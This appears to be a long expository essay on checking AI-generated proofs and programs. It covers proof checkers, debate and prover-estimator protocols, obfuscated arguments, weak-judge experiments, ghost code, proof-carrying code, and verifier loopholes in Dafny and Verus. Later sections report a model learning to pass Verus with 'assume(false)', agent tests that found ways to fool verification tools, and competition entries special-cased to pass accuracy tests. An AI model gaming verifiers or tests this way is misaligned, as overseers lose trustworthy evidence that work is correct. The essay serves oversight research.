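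The project writes its correctness proof in Lean. Using Lean to show that a program follows Lean's rules is not circular, though a kernel bug could affect that proof too. But to prove that the rules themselves never lead to a contradiction, the project has to assume something stronger than Lean's theory, such as the existence of enough inaccessible cardinals.

Metamath Zero simplifies the checker's task by requiring a proof to state which definitions to unfold, and where, when two expressions are equal because of a definition. The checker follows these instructions without searching for a strategy, so its running time is roughly proportional to the size of the proof file. Carneiro reports that it can check a translation of Metamath's main library, which contains tens of thousands of theorems, in well under a second. The prover has to do more work and write longer files, but this is probably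 worthwhile when the prover is an AI system and the checker is the part that people must trust.

Carneiro designed the Metamath Zero checker to be small enough to verify down to its machine code, with Metamath Zero itself checking the proof. Users state their own axioms in its logic, so a correct checker shows only that a theorem follows from the axioms in the file. Someone still has to read those axioms and decide whether to accept them.

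## Debate and interactive proof when the judge lacks the concepts

Every checker described so far reads the whole proof. A judge can often read much less if two AI systems argue for opposite answers and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. A debate might settle whether a proof in B is valid even if the proof is too long to read.

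### Following a dispute down to one step

For example, in the road network, T₄₀(x, y) means that one can get from x to y in at most 2^40 steps. Suppose one AI system, the prover, claims that T₄₀ holds for two particular places, and another, the challenger, denies it. The judge doesn't ask for a written route, because it could list more than a trillion roads.

1. The prover names a place z that is supposed to lie halfway.
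2. The challenger picks the half it considers impossible, either from x to z or from y to z.
3. They repeat this for the chosen half, which now has at most 2^39 steps.
4. After 40 rounds, the dispute is about whether a single road joins two places, and the judge looks at the map.

If there is a route, the prover can name a real halfway point every time and win. If there isn't, at least one half is impossible whichever z the prover names, so the challenger can always pick a false claim. In the compact version of T₄₀, the quantifier "there is a z" corresponds to the prover's move and "for every u" to the challenger's.

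A dispute over a formal proof can be settled the same way. The prover describes the checker's memory halfway through its run, the challenger picks a half to dispute, and they repeat this until one step remains. But the memory has to hold every lemma that the checker will use again, so the judge may have to read a lot. A variant called cross-examination avoids this by having the prover write out the entire run and the challenger point to one alleged mistake. The judge then reads only what it needs to check that mistake.

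In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show that if a computation is written as a circuit of s simple logic gates, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. The challenger uses log₂ s bits to identify a gate, and the judge then reads the value the prover gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit of 2^40 gates, 43 bits are enough. No protocol can do much better in general, because if the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and the prover still has to write down a value for every gate.

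### A game of questions

In 1994, long before AI debate, the logicians Pavel Pudlák and Samuel Buss found a similar connection between proof length and questioning. They described a game about tautologies, which are formulas built with "and", "or" and "not" that are true whatever the truth values of their parts. One player, the liar, claims to know truth values that make a tautology false. The other asks whether various formulas are true under those values, and wins when the answers contradict each other in an obvious way. For example, the liar might say that P is true and Q is true, but "P and Q" is false. The number of questions needed to win is, up to a constant factor, the logarithm of the number of lines in the tautology's shortest proof in an ordinary proof system with lemmas.

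The earlier example with Start and Step shows why. Suppose the liar accepts P(0) and every sentence "if P(k) then P(k + 1)" for k below 1,024, but denies P(1,024). The questioner asks about P(512). If the liar accepts it, the questioner next searches between 512 and 1,024, and otherwise between 0 and 512. After ten such questions, the liar has accepted P(k) and denied P(k + 1) for some k, which contradicts the accepted sentence "if P(k) then P(k + 1)".

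The same search works on any proof. If the liar denies the last line, the questioner asks whether all the lines in the first half are true, and keeps halving until it finds a line that the liar denies after accepting everything before it. A few more searches of the same kind expose the contradiction. Conversely, a strategy that always wins within r questions gives a proof with roughly 2^r lines, because there are at most 2^r sequences of answers and the proof can treat each as a separate case.

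Only the number of questions counts in the game, not their length, even though a question about half the lines of a proof can be as long as those lines. In cross-examination, by contrast, the challenger only has to give the location of a mistake.

### How much expansion a debate can absorb

Removing E's concepts from a proof can make it exponentially longer, or longer by a tower of exponentials. If each round halves the disputed part, the number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps:

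| Steps in the expanded proof | Rounds of debate |
|---|---|
| 2^40 | 40 |
| 2^65,536 | 65,536 |
| 2^(2^65,536) | 2^65,536 |

At one minute per round, the first debate takes 40 minutes, the second takes about six and a half weeks, and the third could never finish. Debate can therefore handle an exponential expansion, such as the one caused by unfolding definitions naively, but it removes only one level from a tower of exponentials. Splitting each claim into 1,000 parts instead of two reduces the number of rounds only by a factor of about ten. These conclusions come from arithmetic, not a published theorem, and they assume that each claim splits into parts of similar size. If an argument is a long chain and the debaters can only work back one link at a time, they may need as many rounds as there are links.

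For ACA0 and PA, where the growth is tower-sized, following the dispute into the PA proof is therefore infeasible in the worst case. If the judge in the game with Start and Step accepts only questions about P for particular numbers, exposing someone who denies P(t(n)) takes about t(n − 1) questions. If the judge also accepts questions about the lines of the proof that uses the lemmas P₁, P₂ and so on, and recognises the logical axioms for "for all" and "there exists", the number of questions is roughly proportional to log n, because that proof has polynomially many lines in n. This second bound extends Pudlák and Buss's argument, since their theorem is about propositional logic.

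An overseer would therefore do better to hold the debate about the E-proof and use a conservativity theorem to conclude that the result is also provable in B. If the E-proof is short, the debate is unnecessary, because an ordinary checker for E can check the whole proof.

Both the number of rounds and the honest debater's computing power limit debate. The honest debater has to know which half of the argument is wrong, and no computer can work through 2^65,536 steps to find out.

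### When the debaters' computing power is limited

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require the honest debater to win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They represent human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how it reaches its answers. The debaters can predict these answers, but whenever the judge consults the oracle, a person has to answer.

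The halving protocol lets the judge decide whether the prover has correctly reported the output of a computation that takes T steps, uses S units of memory and may consult the oracle. Up to constant factors, the honest debater's work is T log T and the judge's is S log T. The judge consults the oracle only a fixed number of times, however long the computation is. With cross-examination, the judge's work drops to l log T, where l is the length of one question to the oracle. The result also applies when the prover has to find a solution and then argue that it is correct.

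Since people don't always agree, another version allows the oracle's answers to be random. Suppose the prover is an AI system reviewing studies on caffeine and learning. For each judgement, it states a probability, such as a 75% chance that a human rater would find a clear methodological flaw in a certain study. The challenger can stop the debate at any of these estimates. The judge then puts the question to a sample of raters, and the prover loses if the result is too far from its estimate.

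The number of raters depends on a quantity K, which measures how sensitive the outcome is. If changing every answer's probability by at most δ can change the probability of the final result by at most Kδ, the judge needs a number of answers proportional to K². This saves work only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. Even for K = 1, the constants in the published protocol call for about 20 million answers. (A version that the team proved correct in Lean uses different constants.)

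A mathematical proof is close to the worst case. If a proof has T steps and raters reject each correct step with probability δ, the chance that they reject at least one step is about Tδ when δ is small. K is then about as large as T, so the protocol saves nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit in their theorems, which cover only arguments that a person could have checked by reading them in full. The prover must be able to write out the whole argument, and the logarithmic saving applies only to the judge.

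### Obfuscated arguments

In a recursive debate, the prover expands only the disputed part of its argument. This lets the prover cheat in a way that Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call the obfuscated argument problem. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, chosen to be extremely hard to factor. Fast tests show that the number isn't prime but don't reveal a factor.

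A dishonest debater who wants to claim that it is prime can choose a number X and argue as follows:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- It has no other prime factor from X upwards.

At least one of these claims is false, and both debaters know it. But the honest one can't tell which one without learning something about the factors. If it picks a claim, the dishonest debater splits that claim's range again, and most of the smaller claims are true. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere. A dishonest opponent could make the same complaint about a long, correct argument, so the judge can't easily tell the two situations apart.

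Barnes and Christiano discovered how serious this is by running debates between people about physics problems. In their general recipe for such arguments, the debater repeatedly picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After enough repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

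They trace part of the problem to missing concepts. An expert's concepts can make an argument far more compact than any version a layperson could follow. The layperson's version may also be structured so differently that the expert's knowledge doesn't help to find mistakes in it. This is an informal relative of the speed-up theorems, but a conservativity theorem guarantees that a B-proof exists, whereas the expert may trust a concept from long experience without having any argument for it in simpler terms.

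If a formal proof is written out in full, the challenger can run a checker to find the first invalid line, so obfuscation is not a problem. It becomes a problem when the proof exists only as a procedure for producing more detail on request, as it would if the B-proof were too long to write down.

### Estimating where the mistake might be

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the prover splits its claim into subclaims. The opponent, now called the estimator, gives probabilities for them and doesn't have to say which one is false. The prover then chooses a subclaim to pursue. In each round, the prover earns a reward for correctly predicting whether the estimator's previous probability was too high or too low, judged against the new probabilities. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

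Suppose the prover splits the possible factors of a number into q ranges and claims, for each of them, that it contains no factor. If exactly one claim is false, and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each claim a 1/q chance of being false. Whichever range the prover picks will probably contain no factor, so the estimate is off by only 1/q. If the prover repeats this, the error is about 1/q², so the prover gains very little from obfuscation.

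The main theorem gives two bounds on the prover's earnings in a debate with d levels of subclaims. A prover that answers honestly and knows the answers to all its subclaims earns at least 1/ρ^(d + 1) on average, whatever the estimator does. Here ρ measures how unstable the argument is. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, then the answer to the main claim must be wrong with probability at most ρε. Against any prover strategy, some estimator can hold the prover's average earnings to p/ρ^(d + 1) plus a small error η, where p is the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly. The estimator's work is proportional to 1/η² and grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small.

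An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of its present authors found and corrected the error.

Arguments that combine a lot of independent evidence can be quite stable. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The claim that most studies find the drug works then has ρ = 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

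Proofs are much less stable. A proof is valid only if both halves are, so if each half is wrong with probability ε, the whole can be wrong with probability 2ε. That gives ρ = 2 at every level. A proof with 2^40 steps has 40 levels, so the honest prover is guaranteed a reward of only 1/2^41, less than one part in two trillion. To make η smaller than that, the estimator's guaranteed cost would have to exceed 2^82 steps, far more than it takes to read the proof. (The calculation is an application of the theorem that the paper doesn't make.)

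The paper gives mathematical proofs as an example of arguments that may depend too precisely on each part. It suggests requiring machine-checked Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest. The protocol may reject a correct argument if it is unstable, but the guarantee against dishonest provers still applies.

### Why formal proofs are easier than human judgement

Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s that a weak verifier can check very large computations by questioning a single untrusted prover. Roughly, the method turns logical formulas into polynomials, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "P and Q" becomes P · Q. The verifier then asks about the polynomial at random values other than 0 and 1. A prover that makes a false claim about the formula must also make one about the polynomial, and checking a random value is very likely to reveal it.

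The single-prover protocol works only if the verifier knows how the computation works internally. A person can say whether an argument is convincing, but can't meaningfully say what their verdict would be if one of its words had the value 17. A result about interactive proofs relativises if it still holds when all parties can consult an arbitrary black box. The result for two competing debaters relativises, unlike the corresponding single-prover result. Many researchers therefore think debate is better suited to human judgement.

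The checker for a fully formal proof is a program with known code, so "some text of at most N symbols passes this checker as a proof of C" is a statement about ordinary computation. A prover can certify that statement with a succinct cryptographic proof, a technique that goes back to Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali. In one form, the prover uses a hash function to commit to a long encoded text without sending it, then reveals a few randomly chosen parts. The certificate can be far shorter than the text. Blockchains already use such certificates, including those for Cairo programs that Avigad and colleagues studied in Lean.

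An overseer could thus accept a B-proof with a trillion steps after a brief check. But the prover still has to construct the whole proof, which rules out tower-sized ones. A false proof that exploits a bug in the checker's code also gets a valid certificate. And a certificate shows only that a B-proof exists, so the automated overseer described earlier still needs a reflection principle.

The guarantee also holds only if the prover cannot break the cryptography. Guan and colleagues cite recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that would give a faster attack on an elliptic curve problem some cryptography relies on. They question whether scalable oversight should depend on such assumptions.

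### One untrusted prover

Debate also relies on a strong assumption that the two systems are equally capable and one of them argues for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) try to do without this assumption in *How to Avoid Debate*, even when the computation uses human judgement as an oracle. No efficient method can work in every case, because if the result depends on every answer from the oracle, the verifier has to check them all.

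They therefore consider robust computations, whose results stay the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Their fastest protocol for these has three stages:

1. The prover carries out the computation and uses a hash function to commit to every question and answer.
2. It gives a succinct proof that the computation reaches the claimed result with those answers.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε of the questions at random, has the prover reveal its answers, and puts the same questions to the oracle.

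For ε = 1%, the verifier asks 200 questions. A prover that has falsified more than 1% of the answers escapes detection with probability at most about 14%, and repeating the protocol can reduce this. Another protocol needs only one question but requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial, a condition that is more realistic for some databases than for people.

Guan and colleagues replace the cryptography with rewinding. If the verifier controls the computer that runs the AI model, it can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another, so the model's answer to one question can't depend on the other questions. This works even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but not if the prover can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset.

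In a first experiment, Guan and colleagues used an image classifier as the oracle. The verifier needed a median of about 76 questions for computations with up to 67 million calls to the classifier. Verification became faster than direct evaluation at about seven million calls, and took an eighth of the time for the largest computation. These figures exclude a one-time preparation step in which the verifier reads the whole circuit.

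Neither approach helps much with an informal proof whose steps a person has to judge, because such a proof isn't robust. One false step in a million can make it invalid. Chen and colleagues suggest that people could make many tasks robust by putting each question to several raters and taking the majority view. But suppose R people judge each of T steps. Changing half the answers about one step is enough to affect the result, and that is only one answer in 2T. The verifier would then need about 4T random checks, more than the number of steps. (This calculation is an inference from their definition of robustness.)

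### Can the judge learn the concepts?

A debate can only be as good as the judge's decision about the last step. For debate to work at any scale, the judge must be able to understand every concept the debaters use, given enough time and explanation. Optimists about debate sometimes call this a universality assumption. Some of them think debate could be useful even if the assumption is false, because developers can keep the gap between judge and debaters small by having each generation of AI systems help supervise a slightly more capable one. They also stress that the judge only has to understand the branch of the argument that the debaters follow.

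Critics reply that people often fail to explain their concepts to one another, even though they differ from each other far less than future AI systems might differ from people. Smaller steps between generations of models may not help, because a slight increase in a model's general ability could give it concepts that its predecessor lacked entirely.

The results from logic suggest that the answer depends on what counts as understanding. A judge can learn ACA0's rules for sets quite easily, even where translating an argument about sets into PA is hopeless. If E is not conservative, the judge has to accept something new, however long the debaters explain. So the assumption is much more plausible if the judge is willing to learn new rules than if it insists on reducing everything to what it already knows. (Nobody seems to have made this argument about debate, and it covers only concepts that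 one can state formally.)

A person judging an informal argument has no formal rules to apply, and their opinion about a step that uses an unfamiliar concept may be little better than a guess. The theorems don't account for this, because they treat the oracle's answers as the standard of correctness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate leaves open whether debate still works when the oracle answers some questions wrongly.

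Work on single provers has a similar gap. Chen and colleagues begin by asking how to supervise tasks of which we "may only have an obscure understanding", but their protocols give the verifier a description of the computation, as does the protocol that uses rewinding. Needing a description is not a problem for formal proofs, because the checker's code is the description. How to verify work on a task that the verifier can't describe is still an open question.

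### Experiments with weak judges

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested whether debate helps weaker models judge stronger ones. They used programming problems from CodeContests+ and logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. A program can check the answers to both, so the researchers knew when the judge was wrong.

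A stronger model proposed an answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its answer without a reply. In the debate condition, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer and give reasons. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

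| Task | Stronger model and its score alone | Judge and its score alone | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 0.74 | Qwen3.5-35B, 0.65 | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.63 | Gemini 3 Flash, 0.13 | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, 0.61 | Opus 4.5, 0.29 | 15.7 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, 0.65 | Qwen3-4B, 0.52 | −0.2 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 0.68 | gpt-oss-20B, 0.59 | 1.4 points |

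The first three gains are statistically significant. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. Accepting a wrong answer is more dangerous than rejecting a correct one if the judges' verdicts are used as training rewards.

In one successful case, the task was to construct a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposed program rejected s only when s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic was added, it pointed out the correct bound and gave a counterexample. The judge then derived the bound itself, confirmed that a sum of 3 is impossible for three nodes because the minimum is 5, and rejected the program.

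Debate failed to help when the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, or when the judge didn't check what the critic wrote. In one case with gpt-oss, the critic correctly objected that the program failed for n = 0. The judge dismissed the objection, citing a special case for n = 0 that the code did not contain. Elasky and colleagues also measured the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the work. For gpt-oss-20B, this share fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate. In the three successful pairings, it was at least 91% in debate.

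Longer debates made no clear difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's first message gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full exchange in 94% to 99% of cases. Elasky and colleagues caution that they tested only five pairings, that one of the gains shrank when they simplified the judge's instructions, and that better verdicts don't guarantee better models after training.

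The experiments also provide little evidence about missing concepts. Even the weaker models already have the concepts of a tree and a grid, and the most useful criticisms were counterexamples that the judge could work through. A more informative experiment would give the critic a correct objection that depends on a definition the judge has never seen, and vary how much explanation the judge receives.

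In pilot debates about mathematics problems with a single final answer, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense. The models also did this on olympiad problems from the previous few months, which makes memorised solutions a less likely explanation. A critic can refute such a step without showing that the answer is wrong, so the judge would have to grade the reasoning itself.

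## Programs verified with concepts the checker does not contain

A proof about a program often needs a quantity that the program never computes. Programmers who verify software therefore add variables and statements, called ghost code, just for the proof, and the compiler removes them before the program runs.

### A loop with a ghost variable

The following program finds the remainder when we divide a whole number a by a positive whole number b. It subtracts b from a until the result is less than b.

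```
r := a
q := 0              (ghost)
while r ≥ b:
    r := r − b
    q := q + 1      (ghost)
```

We want to prove that the program ends with r < b and a = q · b + r for some whole number q. The ghost lines add a variable the program lacks, q, which counts the subtractions. We can then use the equation a = q · b + r as a loop invariant, a statement that is true whenever the program reaches the top of the loop.

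- At the start, q = 0 and r = a, so the equation is true.
- Each round lowers r by b and raises q by 1, so q · b + r stays the same.
- Since r gets smaller every round, the loop must end. At that point r < b, and the invariant is the equation we wanted.

We can now delete the two ghost lines. No other line reads q, so r takes the same values as before and the shorter program returns the same remainder. The result can no longer mention the variable q, but a number with the right property still exists.

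Filliâtre, Gondelman and Paskevich (2014), in *The Spirit of Ghost Code*, give the conditions under which such a deletion is safe:

- Regular code may not use ghost values. The line "if q > 10 then r := 0" breaks this rule.
- Ghost code may not change regular variables or raise an exception that escapes into regular code.
- Ghost code must always finish.

The last condition is that ghost code must terminate. Suppose it contains a loop that runs forever. If the verifier checks only what is true when the loop ends, it will accept any claim about that point, including 0 = 1, and the prover can then prove anything about the rest of the program. Deleting the loop lets the rest of the program run, but the proof gives no useful information about it. *Predictable Verification using Intrinsic Definitions* (2024) also requires ghost loops to terminate, for the same reason. According to Filliâtre and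 colleagues, VCC, a verifier for C programs, assumed that ghost loops terminate.

Deleting a ghost field can also change the result of a comparison. If two records differ only in that field, an equality test returns false before the deletion and true afterwards.

Filliâtre and colleagues enforce their conditions in a small programming language by labelling each variable as ghost or regular and tracking which functions might change regular data or run forever. They prove that after the ghost code is removed, a program that finished still finishes with the corresponding result, and a program that ran forever still runs forever. Their tool Why3 applies the same method to a larger language. In one of their examples, a queue stores its contents in two lists for speed, and a ghost field holds the same contents as a single list, which makes the specification much easier to write.

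### Ghost code and conservative extensions

Filliâtre and colleagues compare ghost code to secret data that must not leak into public results. Ghost code is also comparable to a conservative extension, though this is an inference. The variable q works like a witness constant, and the rule that ghost code must finish plays the same role as the existence proof that a definition needs.

The comparison breaks down because conservativity is about what a theory can prove, whereas the deletion theorem is about what a program does. A classic example shows the difference. Suppose x starts at 0 and two threads each add 1 to it, each in a single uninterruptible step. In 1976 Susan Owicki and David Gries published a method for proving facts about such programs. It attaches a statement to each point in each thread and checks that the other thread's steps cannot make the statement false. If the statements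 may mention only x, the method cannot prove that x ends at 2:

- The statements attached before the two additions must both be true when x = 0. Neither thread's step may make the other's statement false, so they must both be true when x = 1, and by the same reasoning when x = 2, 3 and so on.
- The statements attached after the additions must then be true for x = 1, 2, 3 and so on, so they don't rule out x = 3.

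Two ghost variables, c and d, solve the problem. Both start at 0. The first thread sets c to 1 in the same step as its addition, and the second thread does the same with d. Then x = c + d is always true. When both threads have finished, c and d are both 1, so x = 2.

When this method's statements mention only x, adding ghost variables lets it prove something new about the original program, so ghost variables are therefore not conservative over it. They are still safe, because deleting them does not change the program's behaviour.

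The deletion theorem also covers only additions to the program. If the proof relies on a false axiom, deleting the ghost code is still harmless, but what we proved about the program may be false.

### Proof-carrying code

Someone who downloads a program may want to know that it reads only memory it is allowed to read. In 1997 George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, in which the supplier sends machine code with a proof that the code is safe. The recipient's computer checks the proof before running the code.

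These proofs usually rely on types, which describe what a piece of memory contains. A typical rule is that if x is the address of a pair whose parts have types A and B, then the memory cells at x and x + 1 contain values of types A and B, respectively. In *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, Appel (2001) explains that most systems at the time had such rules built into the checker's logic. Their designers proved the rules correct on paper, sometimes only for a simplified version of the system. A mistaken rule that also promised a value at x + 2 could let a supplier "prove" that a program is safe even though it reads forbidden memory.

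Recipients of Necula's proofs also have to trust a program that works out from the machine code which formula the proof must establish. Cedilla Systems' version of this program had 23,000 lines of C. A bug in it could make the checker accept a proof of the wrong formula.

Appel's foundational version removes both the type rules and this program from the trusted base. It starts from higher-order logic with a few axioms of arithmetic, and defines safety in terms of the machine itself:

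1. A machine state consists of the contents of the registers and the memory.
2. A formula for each instruction describes how the state after it depends on the state before it.
3. The safety policy removes forbidden steps. For example, an instruction that loads from memory has a next state only if the address is readable.
4. A state is safe if every state the machine can reach from it has a next state. A program is safe if it starts in a safe state wherever we load it in memory.

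Types are then sets of values, and the rule about pairs becomes a lemma that the supplier has to prove. *A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel and Felty, 1999) introduced this approach, which applies the method of building new objects inside the base theory to machine code. The supplier can use a type system that the recipient has never seen, provided it defines the types and proves the rules in the recipient's logic.

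The recipient still has to trust the description of the machine, the safety policy and the proof checker. Appel and Neophytos Michael described a large part of the Sparc processor in about 1,600 lines of logic. Leaving an instruction out of the description can't make an unsafe program pass, because the policy treats missing instructions as illegal. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a checker small enough for a person to examine in machine language.

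Foundational proofs are "much harder to construct", according to *A Syntactic Approach to Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*. Appel and Felty's first model of types could not handle records whose fields change, or certain recursive types, such as a type of functions that take inputs of that same type. But the supplier has to prove a type system's rules only once and can then use them for every program. The trade-off looks even better when the supplier is an AI system, since the supplier does the extra work and the recipient has less to trust.

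### Adequacy theorems

Appel and David McAllester later handled the difficult recursive types by counting execution steps. Roughly, a value has a type "for n steps" if no program can show otherwise within n steps. Iris, a logic for reasoning about programs with several threads, builds on this idea. Its developers defined it inside Rocq, but it has concepts of its own, such as ownership of a piece of memory and an operator called "later". Roughly, "later P" means that P will be true after one more step.

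An adequacy theorem turns a proof in a rich logic like Iris into a statement about what the program does when it runs. That statement doesn't mention ownership or "later", which most people who want to know whether a program works don't care about. Suppose someone proves in Iris, with no assumptions, that a program returns only values with property φ, where φ is an ordinary Rocq property. The theorem then implies that no execution gets stuck, for instance by reading memory the program has already released, and that any value the program returns has property φ.

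The proof for a program with a single thread goes roughly as follows.

1. Iris defines "this program is safe and returns only φ-values" in terms of single steps. Either the program has already returned a φ-value, or it can take a step and, whichever step it takes, the same claim is later true of what remains.
2. Take any execution with n steps. Applying the definition n times shows that the claim is true of what remains at the end, but with n "laters" in front of it.
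3. If the program has returned a value v, this gives φ(v) with some finite number of "laters" in front of it. A separate theorem states that if Iris proves an ordinary statement in this form, the statement is true.

In the example with two threads, Iris keeps the ghost variables in the logic instead of the program, so there is nothing to delete. The adequacy theorem shows that every execution that finishes leaves x equal to 2. This conclusion does not mention Iris, so Iris's concepts are used only in the proof. We still have to trust Rocq and the definition of the programming language, and to read φ.

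An adequacy theorem is similar to conservativity for a class of sentences. Its conclusion cannot use Iris's own concepts and must have the right form. The usual theorem doesn't show that a program halts, because a program that runs forever can satisfy the definition at every step. We can therefore use it to prove the Π1 claim that a program's output is sorted whenever the program halts, but not the Π2 claim that the program always halts.

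The adequacy theorem can be proved in Rocq because Iris is defined inside it. An AI system could in principle invent its own program logic for a difficult task and submit it with an adequacy theorem. The Rocq checker could check both without having the new logic built in.

### Unproved assumptions in Dafny and Verus

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust programs. Both turn a program and its specification into queries for an automatic solver called Z3. Each query combines the axioms, the negation of the claim being checked, and the facts available at that point in the program. If Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that these can't all be true together, the verifier accepts the claim.

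Programmers can also tell Verus to accept things without proof:

- "assume(P)" adds P to what the verifier knows.
- "external_body" makes Verus rely on a function's contract, meaning its precondition and postcondition, without checking the code inside the function.
- "assume_specification" supplies a contract for a function from elsewhere, such as a library that nobody has verified.

Dafny also lets users write "assume" statements, mark a lemma as an axiom instead of proving it, and declare functions whose code is in another language. Real programs need such features because they eventually call an operating system or library that has no proof.

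However, a small mistake in a contract can make false claims provable. Suppose we declare a function next that takes a 64-bit whole number x and returns a 64-bit number greater than x. No such number exists when x is the largest 64-bit number. If next is an ordinary external function, calling it on that number lets us prove anything about the code that runs after the call. If we instead add the contract as an axiom, a proof can apply it anywhere, so every claim in the program becomes provable.

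This happens because contradictory axioms can't all be true together, whatever claim we add to them. The solver therefore correctly returns "unsatisfiable" for every query, so checking its work would not reveal the problem. To rule it out, we would have to prove that some function meets the contract, much as HOL requires a proof that suitable values exist before it introduces new constants.

AI systems have exploited these features. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* cites the developers of AlphaVerus, who found that their model learned to pass the verifier with "assume(false)". A safety filter in another system, AutoVerus, rejected 12% of the candidate proofs. A search for known keywords catches the obvious cases, but not code that exploits bugs in the verifier. The version of Verus used in the project had three known bugs that let ordinary code prove a false postcondition without any such keyword.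 z3's results were correct in those cases too.

### AI agents that write verified checkers

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* describes a project by Tobias Philipp in which AI agents wrote checkers for the answers of solvers such as z3. A solver that answers "satisfiable" can give an example that anyone can test. When it answers "unsatisfiable", it has to supply a certificate, a proof that a checker can follow. Consider four statements:

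1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

A certificate can show in two steps that statements 1 to 4 contradict each other. The first step adds x, citing statements 1 and 2: if x were false, statement 1 would make y true and statement 2 would make y false. The second step derives a contradiction from x and statements 3 and 4. The checker doesn't have to search, because each step lists the statements it uses.

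Certificates can also introduce new symbols. The project's format for z3 allows this only through definitions and Skolem functions, and the checker verifies their form. A more permissive certificate format, common for pure propositional logic, lets the solver add a statement that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, provided this can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. This rule is unsound for formulas that also involve theories such as arithmetic, so the format for z3 leaves it out. As with Suppes's definition of subtraction, whether an addition is safe depends on the theory.

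For most kinds of certificate, the agents first wrote a specification, a simple checker and a correctness proof in Isabelle. They then wrote a much faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus. Since Verus relies on z3, the agents used the new checkers to check every answer z3 had given during the checkers' own verification.

The checkers certified all 3,726 queries that Verus sent to z3 for 20 packages of Rust code. This took about 22 minutes, compared with about 23 for Verus's own verification. The packages were the three new checkers and 17 of the project's own examples, so we can't tell from this result how often the method would work on other people's code.

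The agents wrote about 45,000 lines of Isabelle and 87,000 lines of Rust for the checkers. Humans reviewed only the specifications, about 2,500 lines of Isabelle and a similar amount in Verus. An example from the attack tests shows why this review mattered. One specification required only that the checker never accept a bad certificate, so a checker with a hidden trigger for rejecting good certificates would also have met it.

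In those tests, the checkers rejected every false certificate, but the tests revealed six gaps in the tools and procedures meant to stop agents from cheating. One tool missed an "assume(false)" in a file with an unusual extension, and one attack made the program print "verified" for a proof it had rejected. Philipp reports fixes for all six, though an agent could still tamper with the tools because they run under the agents' user account. Nearly all the agents also used the same AI model, so they might share blind spots.

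The project also found errors in existing tools. A solver called Sundance ignored commands that withdraw an assumption, so it could produce a valid proof about the wrong problem. A correct checker would accept that proof unless it also compared it with the original problem.

### Fast numerical programs that passed their tests

Most AI-written software comes with tests instead of proofs. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) examined the five best entries in a public competition for fast programs that compute QR factorisations. A QR factorisation writes a matrix as the product of a matrix Q, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and a matrix R with zeros below the diagonal. Computers round numbers, so the competition required Q and R to be accurate within set tolerances. The organisers invited people to use AI agents,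 and at least one of the five entries came from someone who reported using them.

All five entries passed every accuracy test in the competition, and the winner ran 107 times faster than the standard routine. Fountoulakis and colleagues then ran all five on 1,050 test cases from the competition's generator, with the same accuracy requirements.

| Entry | Failures out of 1,050 | Types of matrix affected, out of 10 |
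|---|---|---|
| 1st place | 155 | 9 |
| 2nd place | 46 | 2 |
| 3rd place | 327 | 9 |
| 4th place | 3 | 1 |
| 5th place | 357 | 10 |
| Standard routine | 0 | 0 |

Four of the five entries contained special code for matrices that resembled the generator's output. One examined four matrices in a batch and, if they matched a certain pattern, processed only 768 of their 1,024 columns.

A proof of an error bound would cover every input that meets its assumptions. But proving one requires concepts such as rounding error and numerical stability, which formal libraries mostly lack. Fountoulakis and colleagues found that only 13 of roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas in Mathlib concern these concepts. An AI system asked to prove an error bound for a program would therefore have to supply many of the definitions itself. Partly for this reason, the team is building a Lean library of these definitions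 and results.

One could also check each result during normal use, as the solver project does with certificates. This would catch the failures in the table, but it would be slower.

### Irving's quantitative objection

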